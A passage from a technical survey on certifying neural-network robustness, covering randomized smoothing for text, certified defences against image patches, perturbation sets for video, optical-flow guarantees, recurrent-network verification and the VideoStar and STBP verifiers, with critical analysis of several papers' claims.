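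This kind of certificate can therefore scale to a billion parameters, but attention is still an obstacle. As of October 2026, Brau, Piras and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks (*Lipschitz Thinking*).

### Random words

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it works with softmax attention. For text, the noise can be random word substitutions. The smoothed classifier replaces every word with a random choice from a list of related words, classifies the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent label.

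Suppose each list has ten words, and the attacker swaps a word for one whose list shares nine of them. The two random choices can be paired so that they are the same word 90% of the time. After R such swaps, the random copies of the original and altered texts can be paired so that they are identical with probability 0.9ᴿ. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most 1 − 0.9ᴿ, and the answer cannot change as long as

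pA − pB > 2(1 − 0.9ᴿ).

If pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, the certificate covers any five swaps but not six.

The guarantee is stronger if the lists form closed groups whose members all have the same list. Swapping words within a group then has no effect on the random copies, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every combination of swaps. But closed groups are hard to build because a word can be close to two others that are not close to each other. For example, "cool" is close to both "cold" and "fashionable".

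Hiding words at random covers arbitrary replacements, not just synonyms. If each copy keeps 10 words out of 100, two given altered words are both hidden with probability (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 0.81. A lead of more than 0.382 then certifies the label against any replacement of any two words. But the network gets only a tenth of the text, which may be too little.

As with Gaussian noise, these certificates are probabilistic and apply to the vote, not to the original transformer. Since the random copies keep every word in its place, the certificates don't cover insertions or deletions.

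### Votes from narrow bands

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker can fill with anything, such as a printed sticker. Levine and Feizi's 2020 defence against patches hides everything except a narrow vertical band of the image, classifies what remains, and repeats this for every position of the band. For an image 224 pixels wide, with bands that wrap around the edges, this gives 224 votes. The certificate is deterministic because the defence tries every band instead of a random sample.

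If the bands are b columns wide and the patch covers m columns starting at column c, a band touches the patch only if it starts between columns c − b + 1 and c + m − 1, which gives m + b − 1 positions. The attacker therefore controls at most m + b − 1 votes. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so the patch cannot change the label if the winner leads by more than 2(m + b − 1) votes.

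A square patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the image. It can touch 50 bands when each is 19 columns wide, so the winner must lead by more than 100 of the 224 votes, as in a result of 163 to 61. Wider bands show the classifier more of the image, but they also let the attacker change more votes.

Vision transformers suit this method because they can skip the hidden parts of the image. A transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels divides the image into 14 columns of 14 tokens. A band of 19 pixel columns touches two or three of these token columns, so the network can process only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. With 28 tokens, each attention head computes 784 scores instead of 38,416. All 224 votes then take about as much computation as 34 ordinary runs, or less. A convolutional network works on a fixed grid, so it normally has to process the blacked-out pixels too.

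The bound on the number of votes depends only on the patch's width, so the same certificate also covers a strip of that width running the full height of the image. Defending against this much larger region reduces accuracy.

### Masks that hide the patch

PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, hides much less of the image. By default it uses 36 masks, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. An image is certified if the classifier gives the right label under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, a total of 666 masked images.

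The defence first applies each of the 36 masks separately and returns the label if all the results agree. Otherwise, it combines each mask that gave a minority label with every other mask, and accepts the minority label only if all of these results agree with it. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

For a certified image, the mask that hides the patch gives the right label, and so does every pair of masks that includes it. That mask therefore passes the test if the right label is in the minority. A mask that gives a wrong label fails, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the right label.

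This works with any image classifier without changing its attention. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on ImageNet, including a new one. The table gives certified accuracy for three patch sizes, each expressed as a share of the image. Clean accuracy is for the 2% setting.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's smoothing | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
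| PatchCleanser, convolutional network | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| CertMask, vision transformer (as reported) | 84.5 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 |

CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them hide the patch wherever it is. The classifier labels each masked copy. If the labels disagree and one of them appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most frequent one. The rule assumes that the classifier gives the right label to the six copies where the patch is hidden and a wrong label to all the others.

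An attacker can defeat CertMask without fooling every copy in which the patch is visible. By the paper's formula, a 2% patch requires 1,176 masks. If the patch makes exactly six masked copies give the same wrong label, CertMask returns that label, even though the right label has 1,170 votes. The rule also fails if all but one of the copies in which the patch is visible agree on a wrong label. The right label then has seven votes, and the wrong one wins with 1,169.

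Lyu and colleagues prove that their masks cover every possible patch, but not that the vote returns the right label, so the 75.5% is not a certified accuracy in the sense used here. The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful, since 1,176 masked images are more than the 666 that PatchCleanser checks to certify an image with its default masks.

Among the defences Lyu and colleagues discuss that avoid this problem, a vision transformer trained to tolerate masks performed best. It reached 64.9% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, and 82.4% clean accuracy.

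Certified results are lower when an image contains several objects and the classifier has to name them all. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and apply PatchCleanser to each. They measure average precision, which summarises how many of the reported objects are really there and how many of the real ones the classifier reports. On MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 classes, a vision transformer's average precision was 85.3% on clean images and 44.9% when certified against a 2% patch. On PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes, the results were 92.6% and 56.0%. Small objects probably explain much of the gap, because a mask can hide them completely.

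Part of the MS-COCO result relies on a single patch being in only one place. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide a dog and a bicycle from the classifier, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three classes could be certified separately, but no single patch can hide all three, so the classifier always reports at least one. Counting failures by patch position raised the certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%.

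Patch certificates allow unlimited changes inside one region of known maximum size, but none outside it, so they don't cover faint noise spread over the whole image. The guarantee also weakens as the region grows. With patches that cover 32% of the image, PatchDEMUX's certified average precision falls close to zero.

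## Which changes to a video should a certificate cover?

A 16-frame colour clip at 224 × 224 pixels has about 2.4 million input values, compared with 150,528 for one frame. If every value can change independently by up to ε, a neuron that takes input from all 16 frames can have 16 times as many changed inputs as one that takes input from a single frame. Real disturbances tend to be correlated across frames, so several groups have proposed smaller perturbation sets for video, or sets based on a different measure of change.

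### Sets inside other sets

Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, build perturbation sets from three rules. A value can change by up to ε, be tied to another value so that both change by the same amount, or be fixed. Fixing all but a few frames models a brief glitch. Fixing everything outside a box that follows an object models a moving patch. Tying each pixel to the same pixel in the other frames gives a shared perturbation, and tying all the values in a frame together models a brightness change.

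The table shows how many numbers an attacker can choose in a 16-frame clip. The last column gives a larger set that contains the row's set for the same ε.

| Perturbation set | Free numbers | Contained in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every frame | 2,408,448 | |
| Independent noise in two given frames | 301,056 | independent noise in every frame |
| Shared noise | 150,528 | independent noise in every frame |
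| Independent noise in a moving 32 × 32 patch | 49,152 | independent noise in every frame |
| The same noise on the moving patch in every frame | 3,072 | independent noise in the patch |
| A separate brightness change in each frame | 16 | independent noise in every frame |
| One brightness change for the whole clip | 1 | shared noise |
| A change of optical flow | 1,505,280 | none of the above |

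A certificate for a set of changes also covers every subset, so independent noise in every frame is the safest choice when a verifier can handle it. If an attacker can choose which two frames of a 16-frame video to alter, a verifier can either certify once against noise in all 16 frames or certify each of the 120 possible pairs.

The smallest sets of changes may not need a verifier. If the brightness of a whole 8-bit clip can shift by up to 20 colour steps in either direction, there are only 41 possible clips, and running the classifier on all of them gives an exact answer. If each of 16 frames can shift separately, there are about 6 × 10²⁵ possible clips, which is too many to test one by one.

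Shared noise is easier to certify than independent noise because it gives the attacker fewer options. Suppose a classifier detects motion by subtracting a pixel's value in one frame from its value in the next. Shared noise changes both values equally, so the difference stays the same and the classifier is robust to this noise for every ε. Independent noise can raise one value and lower the other, which changes the difference by up to 2ε.

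An attacker limited to correlated changes is no stronger than one who can change each pixel independently, and STBP, the verifier from Varghese and colleagues, gets its advantage from this smaller set of changes. They acknowledge that shared attacks may be weaker, but in one passage they call the correlated attacker a "strictly more powerful adversary" and use this to partly explain the small ε values in their results. They also argue that a longer clip makes the perturbation set larger in volume, which they give as (2ε)ⁿ for n input values, but for any ε below 0.5 that volume shrinks as n grows. A better explanation for the small ε values is that a video network sums over more perturbed inputs, which gives an independent attacker more influence over the output and makes interval bounds looser.

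Few real disturbances also add exactly the same noise to every frame. A speck of dirt that hides a pixel gives it the same colour in every frame, but the size of the change depends on what was behind the speck. Shared noise is a better model of a constant error in the camera's sensor, but video compression may then alter each frame slightly differently, which a certificate for exactly shared noise does not cover. A more realistic set would allow a shared change of up to ε₁ plus a small independent change of up to ε₂ in each frame. This set lies inside the set of independent changes of up to ε₁ + ε₂.

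For moving patches, Varghese and colleagues used an object detector to draw boxes around objects in driving and activity videos, and tracked the boxes from frame to frame. They intend the patches to represent altered road signs and bumper stickers, but each pixel value inside a box can change by at most ε, and the largest ε in their main comparison is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A black sticker on a white sign changes the values by nearly 1. So these certificates cover only faint changes to an object's surface, whereas the patch certificates for images allow any content inside the patch.

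### Measuring change as motion

If a black object moves one pixel to the right against a white wall, the pixels at its edges switch between black and white. The video looks almost the same, but no small ε covers the change. Optical flow describes the change as a small movement. It assigns each pixel a vector (u, v) for how far the content there moves horizontally and vertically between two consecutive frames.

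The usual way to estimate the arrows assumes that a moving point keeps its brightness. For small movements, this gives

fₓu + f_y v + fₜ = 0,

where fₓ and f_y are the rates at which brightness changes across and down the image, and fₜ is its change at a fixed pixel from one frame to the next. Suppose brightness rises by 10 with each pixel to the right and does not vary vertically. If the brightness at a fixed pixel falls by 20 between frames, then 10u − 20 = 0, so the pattern has moved two pixels to the right. The equation leaves v undetermined, so every method for computing flow needs further assumptions.

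In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) measure robustness to changes in optical flow. They extract a flow from each pair of neighbouring frames, alter the flows, and apply them to the original frames to make a new video. The maximum safe radius is the distance from the original flows to the nearest altered flows whose video the classifier labels differently.

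### From infinitely many flows to a grid

There are infinitely many ways to alter a flow, so Wu and Kwiatkowska consider only changes in steps of a fixed size τ, which gives a grid of altered flows. For ℓ2 distance and D flow values, the diagonal of a grid cell is τ√D, so every point is within τ√D/2 of a grid point. They prove that if the nearest adversarial grid point is at distance R from the original flow, the true maximum safe radius lies between R − τ√D/2 and R.

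The proof has to rule out adversarial examples between correctly classified grid points. It uses a Lipschitz certificate around each grid point, with a radius proportional to the correct label's margin over the other labels at that point. If the cells are small enough for that radius to cover them, checking one grid point certifies its whole cell.

Wu and Kwiatkowska describe the search over the grid as a game. Player I chooses a flow, and Player II chooses a position in it and raises or lowers the value there by τ. They take turns until the video's label changes or the distance exceeds a limit. The players cooperate to reach an adversarial example by the shortest route, and the value of the game is the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point.

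A five-frame clip has four flows, each with 50,176 positions, so the players have about 400,000 possible first moves. An exhaustive search is infeasible, so the method computes upper and lower bounds on the game's value.

The upper bound comes from a gradient search for an adversarial example. For each pixel of each frame, the program changes that pixel slightly and measures how much the classifier's loss changes and how much flow appears between the original and the altered frame. Dividing the change in loss by the flow estimates how efficiently a change of flow there can mislead the classifier. The search uses these estimates to alter the flows until the label changes. Any adversarial example gives a valid upper bound, however the search found it.

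The lower bound comes from A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A* keeps a list of partly altered videos and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest estimated total distance. This estimate is the distance travelled so far plus a guess at the remaining distance. If the guess is never too high, the search is called admissible, and no adversarial grid point can be closer than the lowest estimate on the list.

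For images, Wu's *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020) calculates the guess from the correct label's current lead and the Lipschitz constants. The video version uses the size of a grid cell instead. This guess is admissible only if the Lipschitz condition rules out adversarial examples within that distance.

### The HammerThrow video

Wu and Kwiatkowska tested the method on UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 human activities. Their classifier takes one frame per second at 224 × 224 pixels. VGG16, a convolutional network trained on photographs, turns each frame into a list of features, and a long short-term memory layer (LSTM) combines the features over time. The classifier's test accuracy was 99.72%.

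For a five-frame clip labelled HammerThrow, the gradient search found an adversarial example at an ℓ2 distance of 5670.31 after 20 iterations. The classifier labelled the altered video FrontCrawl, a swimming stroke, with 99.86% confidence. This distance is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. After 1,000 iterations, A* had reached a lower bound of 52.95. The upper bound is about 107 times as large, so the bounds only loosely constrain the radius. For a FloorGymnastics clip, the bounds were 146.61 and 2100.45, a factor of about 14 apart.

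If the change were spread evenly over all positions in the HammerThrow clip's four flows, the lower bound would correspond to a change of 0.12 at each position and the upper bound to 12.7. In another example, a barely visible change of flow was enough to fool the classifier, whose label went from LongJump with 100% confidence to FloorGymnastics with 86.10%.

Computing the gradients took around 30 minutes per frame because the program had to alter every pixel separately. Each A* iteration took minutes at first, but later updates of the lower bound could take hours. Both bounds can only improve with more time, but at this speed they are unlikely to meet.

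### Does the guarantee hold?

Wu and Kwiatkowska write that manipulations within the lower bound are "absolutely safe". This would require several things that the paper does not establish.

The method needs an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang note in their survey. If the value used is too small, the grid may be too coarse and an adversarial example can lie between its points. Wu and Kwiatkowska point out that networks with bounded inputs are Lipschitz continuous, but this only shows that a constant exists. They report neither the constant for the VGG16 and LSTM network nor the step size τ. Multiplying the norms of all the layers would give a valid constant, but for a network as deep as VGG16 it would probably be so large that the grid would have to be extremely fine. The condition also gets harder to meet as the search approaches an adversarial example,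 because the correct label's lead shrinks towards zero there.

Even with a valid constant, 52.95 is a lower bound only on the distance to an adversarial grid point. By the paper's theorem, the bound for all altered flows is half a cell diagonal smaller. The HammerThrow clip has 200,704 flow positions, so half a diagonal is 224τ, and the bound is positive only if τ is below about 0.24.

Another gap is that the grid measures distance between flows, while the Lipschitz constant bounds how much the scores change when pixels change. Combining them requires a bound on how much the pixels can change when the flow changes by a given amount. Wu and Kwiatkowska say that this depends on the method for extracting flow and do not pursue it, and Wu's thesis also leaves it open. The relation varies widely within a single frame. Shifting the content of a plain wall by one pixel changes almost nothing, while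 shifting a sharp black-and-white edge can change a pixel's value by the full 255 steps. Without a bound on this relation, one cannot choose a τ for which the proof works.

Some changes to a video also leave its optical flow unchanged. Motionless videos of a dog and a cat both have zero flow, so the distance between their flows is zero. The guarantee therefore cannot cover every video whose flow is close to the original's. At most, it covers videos made by applying altered flows to the original frames.

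Brightness is a more practical example. If every frame brightens by the same amount, fₓ, f_y and fₜ stay the same, and so does the flow. Wu and Kwiatkowska found that brightening a frame hardly affected the extracted flow, and they regard this as an advantage because the motion in the scene has not changed. But their classifier takes the frames themselves as input, so changing the brightness can still change its output.

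They therefore tested brightness separately, by adding the same amount to every pixel in a frame and measuring distance in pixels. After ten iterations the lower bound for the HammerThrow clip was 548.68. Raising all 150,528 values of one frame by one unit gives a distance of 388, and doing so in two frames gives 549. The bound thus corresponds to brightening two of the five frames by one unit each, or the whole clip by 0.63 units, which is less than one colour step if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Running the classifier on 41 brightness levels would give a much stronger guarantee for changes that affect the whole clip equally.

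The frames may also be too far apart for the flow equation, which assumes small movements. They are a second apart, and a hammer thrower can make a full turn in that time, so the arrows between two frames may not follow the athlete's motion.

### Errors that build up over time

The LSTM in this classifier is a type of recurrent layer, which processes a video one frame at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, as a memory of earlier frames. In the simplest recurrent network, the new state is

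aₜ = σ(W aₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the current frame or its features, aₜ₋₁ is the previous state, and σ is an activation function. The weights W and U are the same at every step. Written out in full, the network has one layer per frame, and each layer receives new perturbed inputs as well as the previous layer's output.

Interval bounds can grow quickly in such a network. Suppose the state consists of two numbers and W rotates it by 45 degrees at each step. Rotation doesn't change the state's length, but interval bounds enclose each rotated square in an upright one that is √2 times as wide. After 16 frames the intervals are 256 times as wide as at the start, even if no frame adds any noise.

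Linear relaxation handles the rotation exactly but still adds an error at every activation function. If each frame adds an error e and the recurrent weights multiply the existing error by g, the total after T frames is e(1 + g + … + gᵀ⁻¹). With g = 1.2, the total is about 5e after 4 frames and 87e after 16. With g = 0.8, it never exceeds 5e. In practice e tends to grow too, as it does in the later layers of a transformer.

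Like attention, LSTMs multiply uncertain quantities together. Each unit has three gates, values between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to output. At every step, the unit multiplies each gate by another uncertain quantity.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first method to compute certified bounds for recurrent classifiers, including LSTMs. It encloses each product between two planes, found by gradient descent, and then works backwards from the output as CROWN does. The method perturbs every frame independently within the same radius and uses binary search to find the largest radius it can certify. It can also perturb one frame at a time, which shows where in the sequence the certificate is weakest.

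For networks that read handwritten digits as short sequences, the certified radius generally shrank as the number of steps grew. Attacks also succeeded with smaller changes on longer sequences, so length seems to make the networks less robust as well as harder to verify. Certifying 1,000 samples on 16 graphics processors took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for those with 14.

Later methods tighten these bounds. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) finds the planes by linear programming, then uses splitting and gradient descent to refine them for the certificate being proved. Lin and Hong's *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts from POPQORN's bounds and splits the ranges of a few influential neurons. It splits neurons at early time steps first, because a tighter range there also tightens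 the ranges at every later step.

Splitting helps less as sequences get longer. Lin and Hong raised ε in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds first failed, and then tried splitting at that ε. For LSTMs with 16 hidden units on MNIST, the results were:

| Time steps | Samples where the original bounds failed | Certified after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 23 |
| 2 | 43 | 32 |
| 4 | 50 | 24 |
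| 7 | 50 | 8 |

In this test, a gain in radius of as little as 0.001 can count as a success. The LSTMs are also small, with at most 32 hidden units and sequences of at most seven steps. Simple ReLU networks with 64 hidden units showed a similar decline on CIFAR-10 images cut into sequences, where splitting recovered 32 of 50 failed certificates with 8 steps and 12 of 50 with 32 steps.

Wu and Kwiatkowska's Lipschitz constant has the same problem, even though they do not bound the LSTM step by step. If each step can multiply a change in the state by 1.2, a change in the first of 16 frames can grow by a factor of about 15 before it reaches the output. A valid constant has to allow for this growth, and a larger constant requires a finer grid. A 3D CNN avoids this source of growth because its number of layers does not depend on the length of the clip.

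## How are bounds carried through a three-dimensional convolutional network?

A 3D convolution slides a small block of weights across the frame and along the clip. Each output neuron is a weighted sum of the pixels under the block, so a block that spans three frames can compare or average them. For a clip of fixed length this is a linear layer, and the rest of a 3D CNN uses the same kinds of layers as an image network. Interval bounds, star sets and CROWN therefore apply without new mathematics. The main difficulty is the number of values a verifier has to store, and the main way to reduce it is to use the fact that neighbouring frames often change together.

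### Star sets of videos

Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*, extended star sets from images to videos and named the result VideoStar. The anchor and generators are whole videos, and linear inequalities again constrain the generators' weights α₁, …, αₘ.

For example, suppose one pixel has the values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 over three frames, and noise can change each value independently by up to 0.1. The anchor is (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), the generators are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the constraints keep each α between −0.1 and 0.1. The temporal filter (0.5, −1, 0.5) subtracts the middle value from the average of its neighbours. It maps the anchor to −0.15 and the generators to 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The output z is therefore within −0.15 ± 0.2, which is the range from −0.35 to 0.05.

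Because this range crosses zero, the approximate method adds a variable α₄ for the ReLU's output, with the constraints α₄ ≥ 0, α₄ ≥ z and α₄ ≤ 0.125z + 0.04375. These constraints describe the same triangle as for images.

Up to this point, the verifier can find a neuron's range by adding absolute values, because each α varies independently. The new constraints link α₄ to the other three. From the second layer on, finding a neuron's tightest range therefore requires solving two linear programs, one for its lowest value and one for its highest, so a layer of m neurons can require 2m.

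Storage is a second limit. Independent noise needs one generator per input value, and each generator has as many values as the whole video. For a 16-frame colour clip at 224 × 224 pixels, that is 2.4 million generators with 2.4 million values each, or 23 terabytes at four bytes per value. Most of these values are zero at first, but each convolution makes more of them nonzero. Sharing the noise across frames cuts the number of generators by a factor of 16, but they still take up about 1.5 terabytes.

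Some disturbances need far fewer generators. VeriVITAL's *Application Domains*, a page by the Vanderbilt University group that develops the method, lists uneven brightness across an MRI scan as a perturbation to model. If the scanner multiplies each value x by 1 + αb, where b is a fixed smooth pattern, the altered scan is x + α(xb), and the single generator xb describes the whole set exactly. Gamma correction, also on the list, raises each value to a power. The result is not linear in that power, so a star set can only enclose the altered scans.

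### What VideoStar has verified

Varghese and colleagues quote the results below for VideoStar, which was tested on 215 videos made from the German traffic-sign photographs. Each video has 16 frames.

| ε | Videos verified | Share (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 196 | 91.16 | 222 |
| 2/255 | 161 | 74.88 | 460 |
| 3/255 | 123 | 57.21 | 1,044 |

The unverified videos may still be robust. With a larger ε, more ReLU inputs can be either positive or negative, which loosens the bounds and adds variables and linear programs. At 3/255, the full test would take about 62 hours on one machine.

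These runs used a relaxed variant, which solves linear programs for only some of the neurons and uses rough ranges for the rest. It therefore solves at most 2m programs per layer, the count that Varghese and colleagues give as the reason for the long runtimes.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the tool, which calls the same representation VolumeStar because the frames can also be slices of a medical scan. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits, with noise in all frames. The tool verified seven of the ten at each of the three values of ε, in 35 to 38 seconds on average. The other three were unknown because the bounds were too loose. Ten videos are too few for a precise estimate of the share the tool can verify for this network, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Tumlin and colleagues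 present the test as a demonstration of feasibility and say that the number of frames and the frame size limit scale.

The tool's documentation also lists C3D and I3D, two well-known video networks, as applications. Both originally used max pooling, which is not among the supported 3D layers listed in VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*. The list does include average pooling, which is linear and therefore handled exactly. Verifying either network would probably require changing it first. The published tests use much smaller networks.

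### Tying the noise together

Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), the verifier from Varghese and colleagues, starts from the rules for tied and fixed values that define its perturbation sets. It first lists the numbers that the attacker can choose freely, δ₁ to δ_q. For each first-layer neuron, it then adds up all the weights that multiply the same free number. If a_r is the total for δ_r, and δ_r can range from −ε_r to ε_r, the neuron can move by at most

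ε₁|a₁| + … + ε_q|a_q|

in either direction. The bound is exact, because an attacker can set every δ_r to whichever end of its range has the sign that helps.

With ε = 0.1 and independent noise in each frame, the output of the filter (0.5, −1, 0.5) can change by up to 0.1 × (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.2. If all frames share the same noise, its total weight is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0, so the output cannot change. The output of the filter (0.5, 1, 0.5) can change by up to 0.2 in both cases. Shared noise therefore narrows the output range for filters that compare frames, but not for filters that average them.

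A star set or zonotope with one generator per free number gives the same first-layer range. In the example, the generator is (1, 1, 1), the filter maps it to 0, and the output stays at −0.15. Varghese and colleagues write that their formula is tighter than a zonotope at this layer, but this holds only if the zonotope gives each frame its own generators. The formula's advantage is speed, since a program can evaluate it with an ordinary convolution.

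Many networks pad the clip with blank frames so that the output has as many frames as the input. At the first frame, the filter (0.5, −1, 0.5) then covers one blank frame and two real ones. The weights on the real frames sum to −0.5, so shared noise can move the output by 0.05. The general formula above gives this value. Varghese and colleagues also give a shortcut that sums the filter's weights over time, but it would incorrectly return 0 at a padded edge.

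### A gain of one fifth

Varghese and colleagues measured the effect on a network for ten-frame MNIST videos and found that the shared-noise formula made the ranges after the first convolution only about 1.20 times narrower than IBP did. If a filter's three weights over time were independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean zero, the ranges would be about √3, or 1.73, times narrower. The trained filters seem to do more averaging of frames than comparing them, which would make sense for a task where one frame is often enough to recognise the digit. Networks that depend more on motion might gain more, but the paper has no such measurement for its activity videos.

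In the later layers the ranges stayed between 1.16 and 1.23 times narrower. The first-layer gain persists, but later layers add no new gain because IBP does not track which neurons vary together. Suppose two first-layer neurons copy the same pixel from different frames, with values well above zero, and a second-layer neuron subtracts one from the other. Noise of up to 0.1 that is the same in both frames cannot change the difference, but IBP's bounds allow it to change by up to 0.2.

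A star set, a zonotope or CROWN would still cancel the noise in the second layer. This matters for video because a network may find edges within each frame before comparing them across frames.

### Lipschitz propagation after the first layer

STBP can also use interval bounds for the first layer only and a Lipschitz constant for the remaining layers. Let r be the largest half-width of the intervals for the d first-layer outputs, c the vector of their midpoints, and L the product of the norms of the remaining weight matrices. Every point within the intervals is at most r√d from c, so each final score stays within Lr√d of its value at c.

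The factor √d can be large. If the first layer of the ten-frame MNIST network keeps the frame size, it has at least 7,840 outputs, and a half-width of 0.01 becomes a length of at least 0.89. But the verifier applies this factor only once, while IBP can loosen its bounds by as much at every layer, as it does with repeated rotations in a recurrent network. In a stack of 100-neuron layers whose weight matrices preserve length and have entries of ±0.1, IBP multiplies an interval's half-width by 10 at each layer. After three layers, IBP's half-width has grown by a factor of 1,000, while the Lipschitz bound is only 10 times the original half-width.

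Both routes are sound in theory. In a program, the Lipschitz route is sound only if the computed L is at least the true Lipschitz constant, and L is easy to underestimate for a convolution. The filter (1, 1, 1) has norm √3 as a vector, but as a convolution it turns a long constant signal into one three times as large, so its true norm is close to 3. Varghese and colleagues say they compute spectral norms but do not explain how they do so for convolutions.

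### Certified accuracy and what it covers

The main experiments use small 3D CNNs with two or three convolutional layers:

- The MNIST networks classify videos of handwritten digits.
- The UCF-101 network distinguishes 5 of the 101 activities in 30 frames of 32 × 32 pixels. A version for all 101 classes at 256 × 342 pixels was only 50.8% accurate and had 85 times as many inputs.
- The Udacity network picks one of three steering classes from dashboard video, also in 30 frames of 32 × 32 pixels.
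- The Synapse networks label 3D scans of brain tissue as excitatory or inhibitory.

The columns cover different perturbation sets. The IBP and CROWN-IBP columns allow independent noise everywhere. The next column is for STBP with Lipschitz propagation and no patch constraint, which presumably means the noise is shared across all frames or slices. The last column is for STBP with noise only inside patches. Each cell gives certified accuracy in per cent at ε = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

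| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | IBP, independent | CROWN-IBP, independent | STBP, shared | STBP, patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 frames of 8 × 8 | 93.1 | 0 / 1.2 / 53.2 | 17.9 / 70.0 / 82.0 | 15.2 / 63.0 / 91.2 | 20.5 / 79.5 / 92.0 |
| MNIST, 10 frames of 28 × 28 | 91.3 | 0 / 53.2 / 69.1 | 15.8 / 87.4 / 88.2 | 83.2 / 90.6 / 91.3 | 89.2 / 91.1 / 91.2 |
| UCF-101, 5 classes | 74.4 | 0 / 0 / 20.0 | 0 / 2.1 / 49.9 | 7.3 / 18.4 / 48.6 | 12.3 / 19.4 / 61.9 |
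| Udacity | 84.2 | 0 / 0 / 70.0 | 0 / 5.6 / 84.2 | 0 / 74.3 / 84.2 | 84.2 / 84.2 / 84.2 |
| Synapse, 32 × 32 × 32 | 72.9 | 0 / 19.8 / 72.9 | 0 / 71.8 / 72.9 | 1.1 / 72.9 / 72.9 | 72.9 / 72.9 / 72.9 |
| Synapse, 64 × 64 × 64 | 73.0 | 0 / 0 / 73.0 | 0 / 8.2 / 73.0 | 0 / 0 / 73.0 | 0 / 33.3 / 73.0 |

Varghese and colleagues describe their results as up to 1.7 times higher certified accuracy under identical perturbation budgets, but only ε is identical. Their main comparison sets CROWN-IBP, which has to handle noise everywhere, against the patch column, which covers only noise inside a patch. The shared-noise column appears in the appendix, and there CROWN-IBP certifies more videos in four of the 18 comparisons above, even though it covers a larger set of perturbations. For example, at ε = 0.001 it certifies 70.0% of the small MNIST videos, while STBP certifies 63.0%.

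Even the shared-noise column combines two changes, the smaller perturbation set and the Lipschitz bound. On the larger MNIST network, STBP certified 83.2% at ε = 0.01, while IBP certified 53.2% at ε = 0.001. A first-layer gain of 1.20 is too small to explain this difference, so most of it must come from Lipschitz propagation. A column for Lipschitz propagation with independent noise would show how much, but the paper doesn't include one.

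The CROWN-IBP results are also odd, because certified accuracy on the small MNIST network is 82.25% even at ε = 0.00001, where plain IBP certifies 89.1%. CROWN-IBP runs IBP through the hidden layers and then one backward pass from the output, which should be almost exact for such tiny input changes. CROWN-IBP is also the name of a training method, so this column may come from separately trained, less accurate networks.

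On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of a colour step, so no other 8-bit video is that close to the original. Such a certificate can still cover real changes made before the program shrinks the frames, because averaging many pixels produces fractional values. But of the three values in the table, only ε = 0.01 allows a change of a full colour step at the network's input. At that value, shared noise leaves 7.3% on UCF-101 and nothing on Udacity. VideoStar's traffic-sign results are for one to three colour steps.

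High certified accuracy can also mean that a network ignores its input. The two Synapse networks classify 129 of 177 and 257 of 352 scans correctly, almost exactly the same share. That is what would happen if both always gave the more common label. Varghese and colleagues do not report the class balance, so the table cannot rule this out for Synapse or for Udacity, where one of the three steering classes may well dominate. (Their text claims over 85% certified accuracy under patches for driving and medical data, which is above the clean accuracy of all three networks.)

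### The patches in ST-Bench

The patch experiments use *ST-Bench* (2026), a public dataset of object tracks and bounding boxes for the UCF-101 and Udacity videos. The UCF-101 part is large enough to require two downloads. The object detector YOLOv12 generated the boxes.

A certificate covers the box in the dataset, which may not match the object if the detector misplaced it. Low resolution is another problem, because the Udacity frames are reduced from 640 × 480 pixels to 32 × 32 for the network, which leaves a road sign 40 pixels wide only two pixels across. As the paper describes it, ST-Bench also doesn't specify networks, values of ε or time limits, all of which VNN-COMP benchmarks do specify, so two groups could use it and get results that can't be compared.

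### Why CROWN ran out of memory

Varghese and colleagues left plain CROWN out of the comparison because it ran out of memory on every network. This is easy to believe for the larger networks, because CROWN bounds each hidden neuron with its own backward pass, which ends with one coefficient for every input value. If the first layer of the UCF-101 network had 16 filters and kept the frame size, it would have 491,520 neurons. With 92,160 input values, the coefficients for that layer would take 181 gigabytes, and each graphics card had 48 gigabytes of memory.

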